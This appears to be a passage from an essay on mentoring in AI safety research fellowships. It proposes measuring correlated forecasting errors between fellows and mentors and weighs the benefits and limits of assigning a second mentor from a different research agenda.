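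A programme could measure shared errors by asking fellows and mentors to forecast the results of experiments that will finish within a few months. At the start, they might each predict how many disguised harmful requests each of 20 detectors will catch. They would do this again near the end with new experiments. Staff could then calculate how strongly people's errors correlated within streams and between them. If fellows' errors became more like their own mentor's but no more like other mentors', the fellows would probably be picking up their mentor's blind spots. If their forecasts also became more accurate, the mentoring might still be worthwhile. This method would work only for questions that can be answered quickly, so it would miss errors about long-term strategy.

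### A second mentor from another agenda

Giving each fellow a second mentor from a different agenda could be another safeguard. By the earlier formula, two mentors whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as 1.3 independent judges, while two whose errors are uncorrelated count as 2. Research on scientists with two dissimilar mentors gives this some support, but it measured career success rather than errors.

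A second opinion helps only if the fellow gives it the right weight. Suppose the outside mentor's errors are typically twice as large as the main mentor's and unrelated to them. A simple average of their ratings is then less accurate than the main mentor's rating alone, because its error variance is (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25 instead of 1. Giving the main mentor's rating four times the weight lowers the variance to 0.8. Nobody knows the right weights in practice, so an outside mentor is probably more useful for raising problems that the fellow can check than for scoring the project. For example, someone who builds simple probes could have asked an SAE fellow in early 2024 whether a simple probe would work as well, and the fellow could have tested this.

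The best time to consult an outside mentor is probably when the fellow is writing the research plan, because the project is still easy to change. Meeting for an hour every two weeks would take six hours over a 12-week fellowship, compared with the 24 hours fellows typically get from their main mentor. The outside mentor should have no say in whether the fellow gets an extension, so that the fellow can admit doubts about the project.

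A second mentor could weaken the main mentor's influence in general, including the part that improves a fellow's judgment, just as outside mentors weakened the link between Swedish students' risk-taking and their supervisors'. A beginner with only 12 weeks could be worse off with two mentors who disagree about everything than with one who is wrong about some things.

Two mentors from different agendas may also share a blind spot if both learned the field from the same people or if nearly everyone in it makes the same assumption. An interpretability researcher and a control researcher might both assume that dangerous AI systems will resemble today's language models. Someone from outside AI safety is more likely to question that, and a PIBBSS fellow who still talks to a supervisor in neuroscience or philosophy can ask them.
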